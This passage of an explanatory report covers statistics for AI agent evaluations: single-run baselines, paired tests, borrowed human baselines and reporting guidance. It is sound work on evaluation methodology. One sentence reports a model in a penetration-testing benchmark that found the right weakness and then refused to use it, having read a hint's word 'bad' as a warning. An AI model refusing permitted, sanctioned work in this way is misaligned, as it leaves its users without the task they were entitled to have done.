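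A check that sometimes accepts wrong answers also sets a limit. Suppose an agent retries until its answer passes the check. If a single attempt is correct and passes with probability p, and is wrong but passes with probability f, the accepted answer is correct with probability

p / (p + f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. For the receipts agent, p is 30%. If the office's check lets through one wrong total in ten, f is 7% and about 81% of the accepted totals are right. On a harder task with a 1% chance of success, only about 9% of the answers accepted by the same check would be right, however often the agent tried. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) showed that this ceiling applies to any task where the check can pass a wrong answer. If a wrong answer also does harm, the best number of attempts is finite. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which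 reviews this work and repeats part of it, reports that this number is often small.

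## What can a baseline that was run only once show?

Suppose the office runs the receipts agent ten times with the notepad but only once without it, and that one run fails. The exact interval for the agent's true success rate without the notepad is 0% to 97.5%. If the run had succeeded, the interval would have been 2.5% to 100%.

### Ten runs against one

The best possible result for the notepad is ten successes in ten runs. The eleven runs then have one failure between them. If the notepad makes no difference, that failure was equally likely to fall on any of the eleven, so the chance that it fell on the baseline's run is 1/11. In general, if the baseline fails its only run and the new condition succeeds in all n of its runs, Fisher's exact test gives

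p = 1 / (n + 1)

This is 0.25 for three runs, 0.17 for five and 0.09 for ten. It reaches 0.05 only at n = 19. (The two-sided value is the same, because the only other possible split puts the failure in the new condition, which is more probable.)

Any failure in the new condition makes the result weaker. With f failures in n runs, the p-value is (f + 1)/(n + 1), so nine successes in ten runs give 0.18. If an agent fails one run in ten, the p-value never falls below 0.10, however many times the evaluators run it, because a single run of that agent would also fail 10% of the time.

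Barnard's test is less strict and gives a p-value of 0.035 for ten successes against one failure. But a low p-value from either test is evidence only that the two success rates differ, not that they differ by much. Even if the agent succeeded ten thousand times in a row with the notepad, its success rate without it could still be anywhere from 0% to 97.5%. The notepad might have made an agent that always failed succeed every time, or it might have removed a rare mistake. More runs without the notepad are needed to tell which.

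### One run on each of many tasks

A baseline that runs once on each of many tasks gives a usable average, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. Claude Code solved 19 of 30 security challenges with one run each, which gives an exact interval of about 44% to 80% for its success rate. The result on any one challenge is as uncertain as a single run of the receipts task.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) reports how much the results of three general-purpose coding agents changed between two runs on the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 practice websites, each with a hidden flag. All three agents used GPT-5 and could spend up to $0.75 per challenge.

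| Agent | Solved in round 1 | Solved in round 2 | Solved in both | Different result in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 59 | 22 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 44 | 23 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 39 | 26 |

Codex solved the same number of challenges in both rounds, but its results changed on 22 challenges. It missed 34 in the first round and solved 11 of those in the second. Concluding from the first round alone that Codex could not solve those 34 would have been wrong for nearly a third of them.

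Estimating consistency or variance also takes at least two rounds. Codex solved 67% of the challenges in each round but only 57% in both. With two runs per task, half the number of tasks whose result changed between runs is an estimate of the variance in the number solved per round. For Codex this estimate is 11, so the standard deviation is √11, or about 3.3 challenges.

### Comparing two agents task by task

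If two agents each attempt the same tasks once, evaluators can compare them with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which the results differ. Suppose the office tries its agent once with the notepad and once without it on each of 30 tasks:

| | Succeeds without notepad | Fails without notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with notepad | 11 | 10 |
| Fails with notepad | 2 | 7 |

The agent solves 21 tasks with the notepad and 13 without it. The 11 tasks it solves both times and the 7 it fails both times do not favour either condition. On the other 12 tasks, the notepad wins 10 and loses 2. If it makes no difference, each of these 12 is like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of at least 10 heads in 12 tosses is

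(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 79 / 4,096

Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.04. Fisher's test compares only the totals, 21 of 30 and 13 of 30, and ignores which tasks each condition solved. It gives 0.07, so pairing gets more information out of the same 60 runs. But McNemar's test can give a value below 0.05 only if the two conditions have different results on at least six tasks, and if they differ on exactly six, the same condition must solve all six.

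Dhakal and colleagues used this test on their first round. Codex solved 13 more challenges than OpenCode (p = 0.015) and 12 more than Pi (p = 0.023). An exact test would give p = 0.015 if 19 challenges were solved only by Codex and 6 only by OpenCode.

The same test can compare Pi's two rounds. Pi solved 19 challenges only in the first round and 7 only in the second, which gives a p-value of 0.03. That is almost as low as the value for Codex against Pi, although the agent, the model and the challenges were the same in both rounds. With three agents, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and something about the servers may also have changed between rounds. A p-value slightly below 0.05 from one round is therefore modest evidence. Codex's lead is more convincing because it appeared again in the second round, when Codex solved 16 more challenges than OpenCode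 and 24 more than Pi.

McNemar's test needs the same number of tries for both agents. Suppose two identical agents have a 50% chance at every task, but one gets three tries and the other gets one. On about 44% of the tasks, only the agent with three tries will succeed, and on about 6% only the other will. With 30 tasks, that is roughly 13 against 2, which would be highly significant under the test. Evaluators with three runs of the new agent can use its first run in the test. They can also average the three runs on each task, subtract the baseline's result, and analyse the 30 differences.

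### One tester and twelve practice machines

In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) compared language models with a professional. They built the twelve privilege-escalation cases that Probst and colleagues later used, each a separate virtual machine with one planted weakness. Most conditions had a limit of 60 steps.

The human baseline was one penetration tester with seven years of experience, who had about five minutes per case and could search the internet and download tools. The tester solved 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. The researchers then gave the tester a hint and a second attempt for each of the three failed cases, and the tester solved two more, for a total of 11.

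These are the tester's results and some of the results for GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the study:

| Condition | Hints | Limit per case | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | None | About 5 minutes | 9 of 12 |
| Same tester | Only on the 3 failed cases | Second attempt | 11 of 12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with command history | None | 60 steps | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with running summary | None | 60 steps | 8 of 12 |
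| GPT-4-Turbo with larger context | None | 120 steps | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with command history | On all cases | 60 steps | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with running summary | On all cases | 60 steps | 10 of 12 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4-Turbo performs comparably to human testers. They do not say how many times they ran each case, but their figures suggest only once. The small model Llama3-8b solved nothing without hints and used 720 steps in total, exactly 60 for each of the 12 cases. The cost table also lists a single benchmark run for each condition.

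With single runs, even the large differences between conditions are uncertain. Replacing the command history with a running summary raised the number of solved cases from four to eight. The model solved the same four cases as before and four new ones, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125.

With the larger context, the model also solved eight cases instead of four, but the researchers had raised the step limit to 120 at the same time. One of the eight successes came at step 100, so the model would probably have solved seven under the usual limit. The rest of the gain may come from the larger context or from chance.

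In that condition, GPT-4-Turbo solved eight of the nine cases the tester solved, and no others. A difference of one case is no evidence that the tester was better, but twelve cases are too few to show that the two were equally good. If the analysis ignores which cases each solved, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points in the model's favour to 40 points in the tester's favour.

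The tester could also learn from earlier cases, whereas the models started every case afresh. In one case, the tester recognised a password from an earlier case, and the researchers note that this distorted the result. Without that success, the tester would have had eight successes, the same as the model.

The limits also differed in kind. When it kept a running summary, GPT-4-Turbo took about 21 seconds to update it and choose the next command, so it would have completed about 14 steps within the tester's five-minute limit. At least three of its eight successes took more steps than that, so it would have solved at most five cases in that time, although a faster server could have let it solve more.

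Finally, the tester received hints only after failing a case, so they could only raise the tester's score. The models received a hint on every case, so a misleading hint could also hurt their scores. Probst and colleagues later saw a model find the right weakness and then refuse to use it because it had interpreted the word "bad" in the hint as a warning. The tester's 11 of 12 therefore combines a first attempt at every case with a second attempt at the failures, while a model's score with hints comes from a new attempt at all twelve cases.

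### What happens when later papers borrow a baseline

Probst and colleagues ran most of their models themselves, but they took the results for the human tester and GPT-4-Turbo from the earlier study, although their own runs stopped after 40 steps. They write that their two best models, which scored 75% and 83%, approach the human baseline of 91%. The models had three tries at each case, with a hint every time, while the tester had one try at nine of the cases and two at the other three. The results table also repeats the tester's nine original successes without the note about the recognised password.

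The different step limits don't affect the borrowed GPT-4-Turbo scores of 33% without hints and 67% with them, as long as the model would have worked the same way with a limit of 40 steps. Happe and colleagues published the step at which each success occurred, and all the successes behind these two scores came by step 36. The limit would matter for the running summary with hints, which scored 83%. Two of its ten successes came at steps 50 and 59, so using that score in a comparison at 40 steps would credit the model with two successes too many.

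The difference in the number of runs is harder to correct. Probst and colleagues report 42% for GPT-4o without hints or added techniques, which is five cases in the best of three runs. GPT-4-Turbo's four cases appear to come from a single run, and its best result might have been five or more with two more runs, so the two scores can't show which model is better.

Dhakal and colleagues took more care with the scores they borrowed. To measure how much specialised security software adds to a plain coding agent, they compared Codex with published results for two specialised systems, using the closest available model each time. They call the remaining gap the "architecture residual", but it can also come from different budgets, their repairs to the benchmark, or chance. If both systems vary as much as Codex did, their scores from a single round will typically differ by almost five challenges even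 if the systems are equally good. Attributing a gap of that size to the architecture would require more runs of both systems.

The safest solution is to rerun the old baseline under the new limits. Evaluators can do this with published software, but seldom with a person, who may remember the tasks or no longer be available.

### One person as the human baseline

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has agents run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The score is the agent's final net worth. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The human baseline was one person with no prior knowledge of the task, who worked for five hours through a chat interface and reached day 67 of the simulation.

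| | Runs | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 |
| Human | 1 | $844 | $844 |

The human comes first when the contestants are ranked by their worst run, but Backlund and Petersson point out that each model had five chances to do badly and the human only one. If the human and a model were equally good, each of their six runs would be equally likely to be the worst. The human's single run would then beat the worst of the model's five runs five times out of six, but it would beat all five only one time in six.

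Backlund and Petersson expect a human's results to vary much less than a model's, partly because the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely in any number of attempts. This is plausible, since several models failed after misunderstanding a delivery date, but they acknowledge that one run gives no variance to compare. In their introduction, they nevertheless describe the models' variance as higher than a human's would be. The final amounts are also hard to compare because the human was still selling when the five hours ended, while the models' runs stopped on different simulated days. Comparing everyone's net worth on day 67 would be fairer.

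One person cannot represent a profession, because people differ in skill. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. Repeating the vending task with the same person would show how much that person's results vary, but estimating how well people in general do requires testing more people.

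The problem also affects time horizons, which depend on how long human experts need for each task. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow cybersecurity tasks and estimated the rest, and it has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. Its uncertainty bands, like METR's intervals, leave out errors in these human times. If every human time were double the true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors in the times for the longest tasks alone could distort the trend, because they mainly affect the newest models.

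A larger human baseline is practical when each task is short. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) reports a baseline from 300 medical students on a test of 1,737 questions. Each student answered about 35 randomly assigned questions on average, so that every question received six independent answers. The average score therefore doesn't depend on one person's ability, and the six answers give a rough idea of how hard each question is.

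### Why evaluators run baselines only once

Repeating a baseline can be expensive. At July 2025 prices, one round of the twelve cases cost about $91 in the GPT-4-Turbo condition with the larger context, so ten rounds would have cost over $900. Happe and colleagues estimated a tester's time at $53 an hour in salary or $159 at commercial rates. At the higher rate, ten testers working an hour each would have cost $1,590. Timing one expert on AISI's longest task, which takes 12 hours, would cost about $1,900 at that rate, if a suitable expert were available. Other baselines run into usage limits, as Claude Code did in the study of 30 security challenges.

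Even so, evaluators often divide their runs badly. Suppose the new agent makes a runs of each task and the baseline makes b runs. If both have the same average within-task variance w on N tasks, chance within tasks contributes

(w / N) × (1/a + 1/b)

to the variance of the difference between their scores. With one run each, the bracket is 2. If the baseline keeps its single run, unlimited runs of the new agent can only bring the bracket down to 1, which two runs of each agent would also achieve. With eleven runs per task to share out, a split of ten and one gives 1.1, while a split of six and five gives 0.37.

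Running the baseline fewer times than the new agent makes sense if each baseline run costs more. For a fixed budget, the comparison is most precise when the ratio of runs is the square root of the ratio of costs. If a baseline run costs nine times as much as a run of the new agent, the best split is three runs of the new agent for each baseline run. A ten-to-one split would be best only if a baseline run cost a hundred times as much.

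### When one run is enough

A program that always does the same thing in the same situation needs to be run only once in that situation. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had language models manage a simulated software company for 500 days, with three runs per model. Their baseline, a simple program with fixed rules for prices, advertising and spending, finished with $15.76 million, compared with $12.63 million for the best run of any model.

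Every run used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulation's chance events, so running the baseline program again would give the same result. The models still needed repeated runs because a model can get different results with the same seed. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, finished one run with $11.31 million and went bankrupt in the other two.

But the program's single result applies only to that seed. The researchers had tried 24 versions of the rules on that seed and reported the best one. The program also chose the most effective advertising channel from the simulator's own table, while the models had to work it out from sales data. The result shows that fixed rules can earn $15.76 million in this particular market. Finding out whether the program usually beats the models would take runs with other seeds.

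One run per task can also be enough when the difference is very large. Happe and colleagues tested an automated tool called traitor, which solved two of the twelve cases. The human tester solved both of those and seven more, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.016. This is good evidence that the tester did better than the tool on cases of this kind, though another tester might have beaten it by less.

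One failure by the baseline cannot support the claim that only the new method can do a task. When a new agent solves a task that the baseline failed once, evaluators can test the claim with little extra work by running the baseline several more times on that task alone, and one verified success is enough to refute it.

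## What should a report of such an evaluation contain?

Bouchari and colleagues published the number of successful runs next to their best-of-three scores. Without those counts, readers could not see that Claude Code did better than the three engineered agents on single tries. Many studies publish less. Several organisations have written guidance on what evaluators should report, but all of it is voluntary and little of it is specific to agents.

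### What current guidance asks for

The US guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft. NIST released it on January 30, 2026, with a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents and is mainly for the technical staff who run them. In early December, the responsible NIST centre's news list showed no final version.

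NIST's draft names two sources of variation in a score, the randomness of the model's output and the choice of tasks, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each task as well as totals. Princeton University researchers commented that the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also ask evaluators to publish how much the results on each task vary, and not to present a single run as proof of a reliable capability. They think a claim should also depend on whether a person will check the agent's work, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for an agent that works alone. These proposals have no official status.

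In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended that evaluators run each test item several times, record the number of runs and how they combined them, and give some measure of uncertainty. The Network also considers it best practice to write down the planned experiments and draft the results report before testing begins. Agent evaluations and the interpretation of results are formally outside the scope of these recommendations, although the Network says that many of the practices apply to agents too.

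As a rule of thumb, the Network advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items and keep the other 20–30% for the final result. This is hard to follow on a small benchmark. With 20 tasks, only four to six would be left for the final result, so it would be better to make the adjustments on tasks outside the benchmark. The Network also notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentage.

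The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues covers benchmark tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, though they say that much of it also applies to cybersecurity. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It is meant for judging how well a developer describes an evaluation, not the quality of the evaluation itself. Under its checklist, a report should include the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and representative results such as the mean or maximum.

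STREAM is most detailed on human baselines. Developers should describe who the participants were, how they were recruited, how well they did, how their test differed from the AI's, and what the evaluators did to get the participants' best performance. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another comparison. For the professional who attempted the twelve privilege-escalation cases, the description would mention that they recognised a password from an earlier case. A later paper used the result without including this detail.

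In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combine a reporting format with a tool that fills it in from public sources. The format is deliberately permissive, so a partly completed card is still valid. They applied the format to more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had published a result, so readers usually have no second measurement to compare.

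STREAM's checklist has no separate item for step limits, excluded runs or near-misses. A careful developer might mention the step limit when describing how the model was tested, but an evaluator could answer every question on the checklist without revealing that the success rate leaves out all the runs that reached the limit. The reproducibility check in Evaluation Cards relies mainly on settings such as the temperature, the prompt and the maximum output length, which do not show when the evaluators stopped a run. The Network refers readers to other documents for questions specific to agents, and the Princeton comment does not discuss step limits, excluded runs or near-misses.

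### How to divide 200 runs

Suppose the office wants to know whether the notepad helps with office tasks in general, and it can do 200 runs in total, 100 for each condition. Those 100 could be ten runs on each of 10 tasks, one run on each of 100 tasks, or something in between.

The best division depends on how much the tasks differ. Assume that the agent has a pass@1 of about 50% and that 60% of the variance comes from differences between tasks, as it did for DeepSWE-preview. Assume also that the notepad's true effect varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

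| Tasks and runs in each condition | One condition's success rate | Difference between the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 12.6 | 5.5 |
| 20 tasks, 5 runs each | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| 50 tasks, 2 runs each | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Adding tasks makes both the success rate and the difference between conditions more precise, but the precision of the success rate improves much more, because both conditions attempt the same tasks.

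*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repeated runs add little to the precision of a single score. On 99 Python problems, they could narrow the intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. The assumptions behind the table give about the same limit, since even with unlimited runs, the standard error of one condition's success rate would be √0.60, or 77%, of its value with one run per task.

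Still, using 100 tasks with one run each has drawbacks. Somebody has to write every task and check its correct answer, which can cost more than running the agent, and pass^3 can't be estimated from one run per task. Twenty tasks with five runs each are a reasonable compromise. For a question about one particular task, it makes sense to use all the runs on that task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used all 52 runs of each combination on the flight-delay program because they wanted to know how much the finished product varied.

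The baseline should get as many runs as the new condition. If the agent made nine runs of each task with the notepad and one without it, the total would still be 200 runs, but the standard error of the difference would rise from 5.0 to 7.8 points. One run per task would also be too few to compute pass@3 or pass^3 for the baseline.

Before spending the money, the office should work out how small a difference the study could detect. With a standard error of 5.0 points, the true difference has to be about 14 points for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the true difference is 6 points, even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would not give an 80% chance, because the notepad's effect varies between tasks. The study would need about 110 tasks, each run five times per condition, for a total of 1,100 runs.

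### The office's report

The evaluators write down their rules before the first run:

- A run succeeds if the right result is in the right file when the agent stops or reaches the limit of 60 steps.
- They exclude a run only if the network or the test computer fails, whatever the agent has done up to then.
- A failed run is a near-miss if a script finds the correct result elsewhere in the folder, under another name or in another format.
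- The main comparison is the difference in pass@1, and k is 3 for both other measures.

The report also names the exact model, the scaffold, the tools and the version of the tasks. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for AI research systems, adds the intended claim and the unit over which evaluators average. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend always giving pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. Here are the invented results:

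| | With notepad | Without notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Runs launched | 100 | 100 |
| Runs excluded | 1 (network fault) | 2 (network fault, full disk) |
| Successes | 58 of 99 | 52 of 98 |
| pass@1, with 95% interval | 58% (39% to 77%) | 52% (32% to 72%) |
| pass@3 | 72% | 66% |
| pass^3 | 42% | 37% |
| Failures stopped at 60 steps | 14 | 19 |
| Near-misses, counted as failures | 6 | 5 |

Below the table, the evaluators print the number of successes on each of the 20 tasks, in the same order for both conditions:

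With notepad: 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

Without notepad: 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 4, 5, 4, 1, 4, 1, 3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

These two short lines let readers recalculate all the success rates in the table. Pass@1 is the mean of the 20 task rates, so it differs slightly from 58/99 and 52/98.

The main result is a difference of 6 percentage points in favour of the notepad, with a 95% interval from −5 to +17. The evaluators subtract the two rates on each task and calculate the uncertainty from the 20 differences. They should call the interval approximate, given what Bowyer and colleagues found about small benchmarks. The study did not detect an effect of the notepad, but it cannot rule out a substantial benefit.

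The other rows show how far this result depends on the evaluators' choices. The three excluded runs were all attempts at tasks that no other run solved. Excluding them hardly matters, because the difference would be between 4 and 7 points however they had ended. The step limit could matter more. If all 33 stopped runs had succeeded with more steps, the two conditions would have been almost level, at about 73% and 72%. The evaluators should therefore limit their conclusion to runs with a 60-step limit, or repeat some tasks with a higher limit.

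### The same runs, reported badly

Suppose the office publishes only this sentence: "With the notepad, the agent solves 75% of office tasks, compared with 45% without it (p = 0.03)."

Both percentages come from the same 200 runs. With the notepad, the agent solved 15 of the 20 tasks (75%) in at least one of five runs. The 45% baseline counts only the first run of each task without the notepad, in which the agent solved nine. The agent with the notepad solved those nine and six more, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03 for that difference. But without the notepad, the agent solved 14 tasks in at least one of its five runs, so with equal numbers of tries the notepad's lead shrinks from six tasks to one.

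Another office might leave out all the runs that reached the step limit. Its success rates would then be 58 of 85 (68%) and 52 of 79 (66%), and it might conclude that the notepad makes no difference. Readers could spot both mistakes with the full table.

A third mistake is to treat all the runs as independent. This would narrow the interval for the notepad condition to between 49% and 68%, about half its proper width, because it ignores the choice of tasks. It would also widen the interval for the difference, to between −8 and +19 points, because it ignores that both conditions attempted the same tasks. In real data, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found that pooling the runs misstated the uncertainty by a factor of roughly two, sometimes overstating it and sometimes understating it.

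### When only three runs are affordable

Most rows of the office's table cost almost nothing to fill in. Evaluators already know how many runs they launched, excluded and stopped, and they can write a near-miss rule in an hour or two. Only the repeated runs are expensive, and evaluators often object, fairly, that they can't pay for so many. A single long run can cost $85, as it did on AISI's range.

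Three runs per task are often a good bargain. On the assumptions above, these are the smallest differences that a study of 20 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting:

| Runs per task in each condition | Total runs | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 14 points |
| 3 | 120 | 17 points |
| 1 | 40 | 29 points |

Going from five runs to three saves 40% of the cost and loses little precision. Going from three to one loses much more.

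Evaluators who need to cut runs should drop extra conditions first. For example, an office that planned to test three kinds of notepad should test one and use the runs this saves to repeat the baseline. Evaluators should then drop the fourth and fifth runs of each task, in both conditions. The baseline's second and third runs should be among the last they cut.

The International Network calls it an open question what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise. *BudgetBench* (2026), which tests memory strategies for agents that run on local models, suggests using 1 to 3 test items per type of task to check that the software works, 5 to 15 for a pilot, 30 to 50 for a rough comparison within one type of task and at least 100 for a ranking. By this standard, the office's 20 tasks are slightly more than a pilot, even if the agent repeats them many times.

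With three runs per task, the office can't say that the agent reliably solves a particular task, since three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of 29%. It also can't report pass@5 or attribute a gain on one task to the notepad.

A report on one long task with three runs per condition must also leave out any claim about which condition is better, unless one condition succeeded in every run and the other in none, and even that is weak evidence.

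### Examples of careful wording

Some studies already limit their claims in this way. *BudgetBench* ran 89 items per task once and describes the result as "an artifact-validation study rather than a powered benchmark comparison". It puts its intervals in an appendix and labels them exploratory, because presenting tight intervals "would create false precision". When it finds no difference, it says only that the current sample does not detect one.

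*FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents gather knowledge about fruit fly genes for scientific databases, describes small differences between models as "point-estimate patterns" and large gaps as observations about this benchmark under a fixed set of runs. It calculates its intervals by resampling the genes and states that they do not measure variation between repeated runs, so readers know which kind of uncertainty is missing.

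The office could use similar wording for its own results:

| Too strong | Supported by the 200 runs |
|---|---|
| The notepad improves the agent. | The agent succeeded 6 points more often with the notepad (interval −5 to +17). We did not detect a difference. |
| The notepad makes no difference. | The results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of 17 points. |
| The agent reliably solves seven tasks. | With the notepad, the agent solved seven tasks in all five runs. |
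| Five tasks are beyond the agent. | No run solved these five tasks within 60 steps, with or without the notepad. |
| The agent almost solved six more. | Six failed runs with the notepad met our near-miss rule. We did not test whether a small change would make them succeed. |
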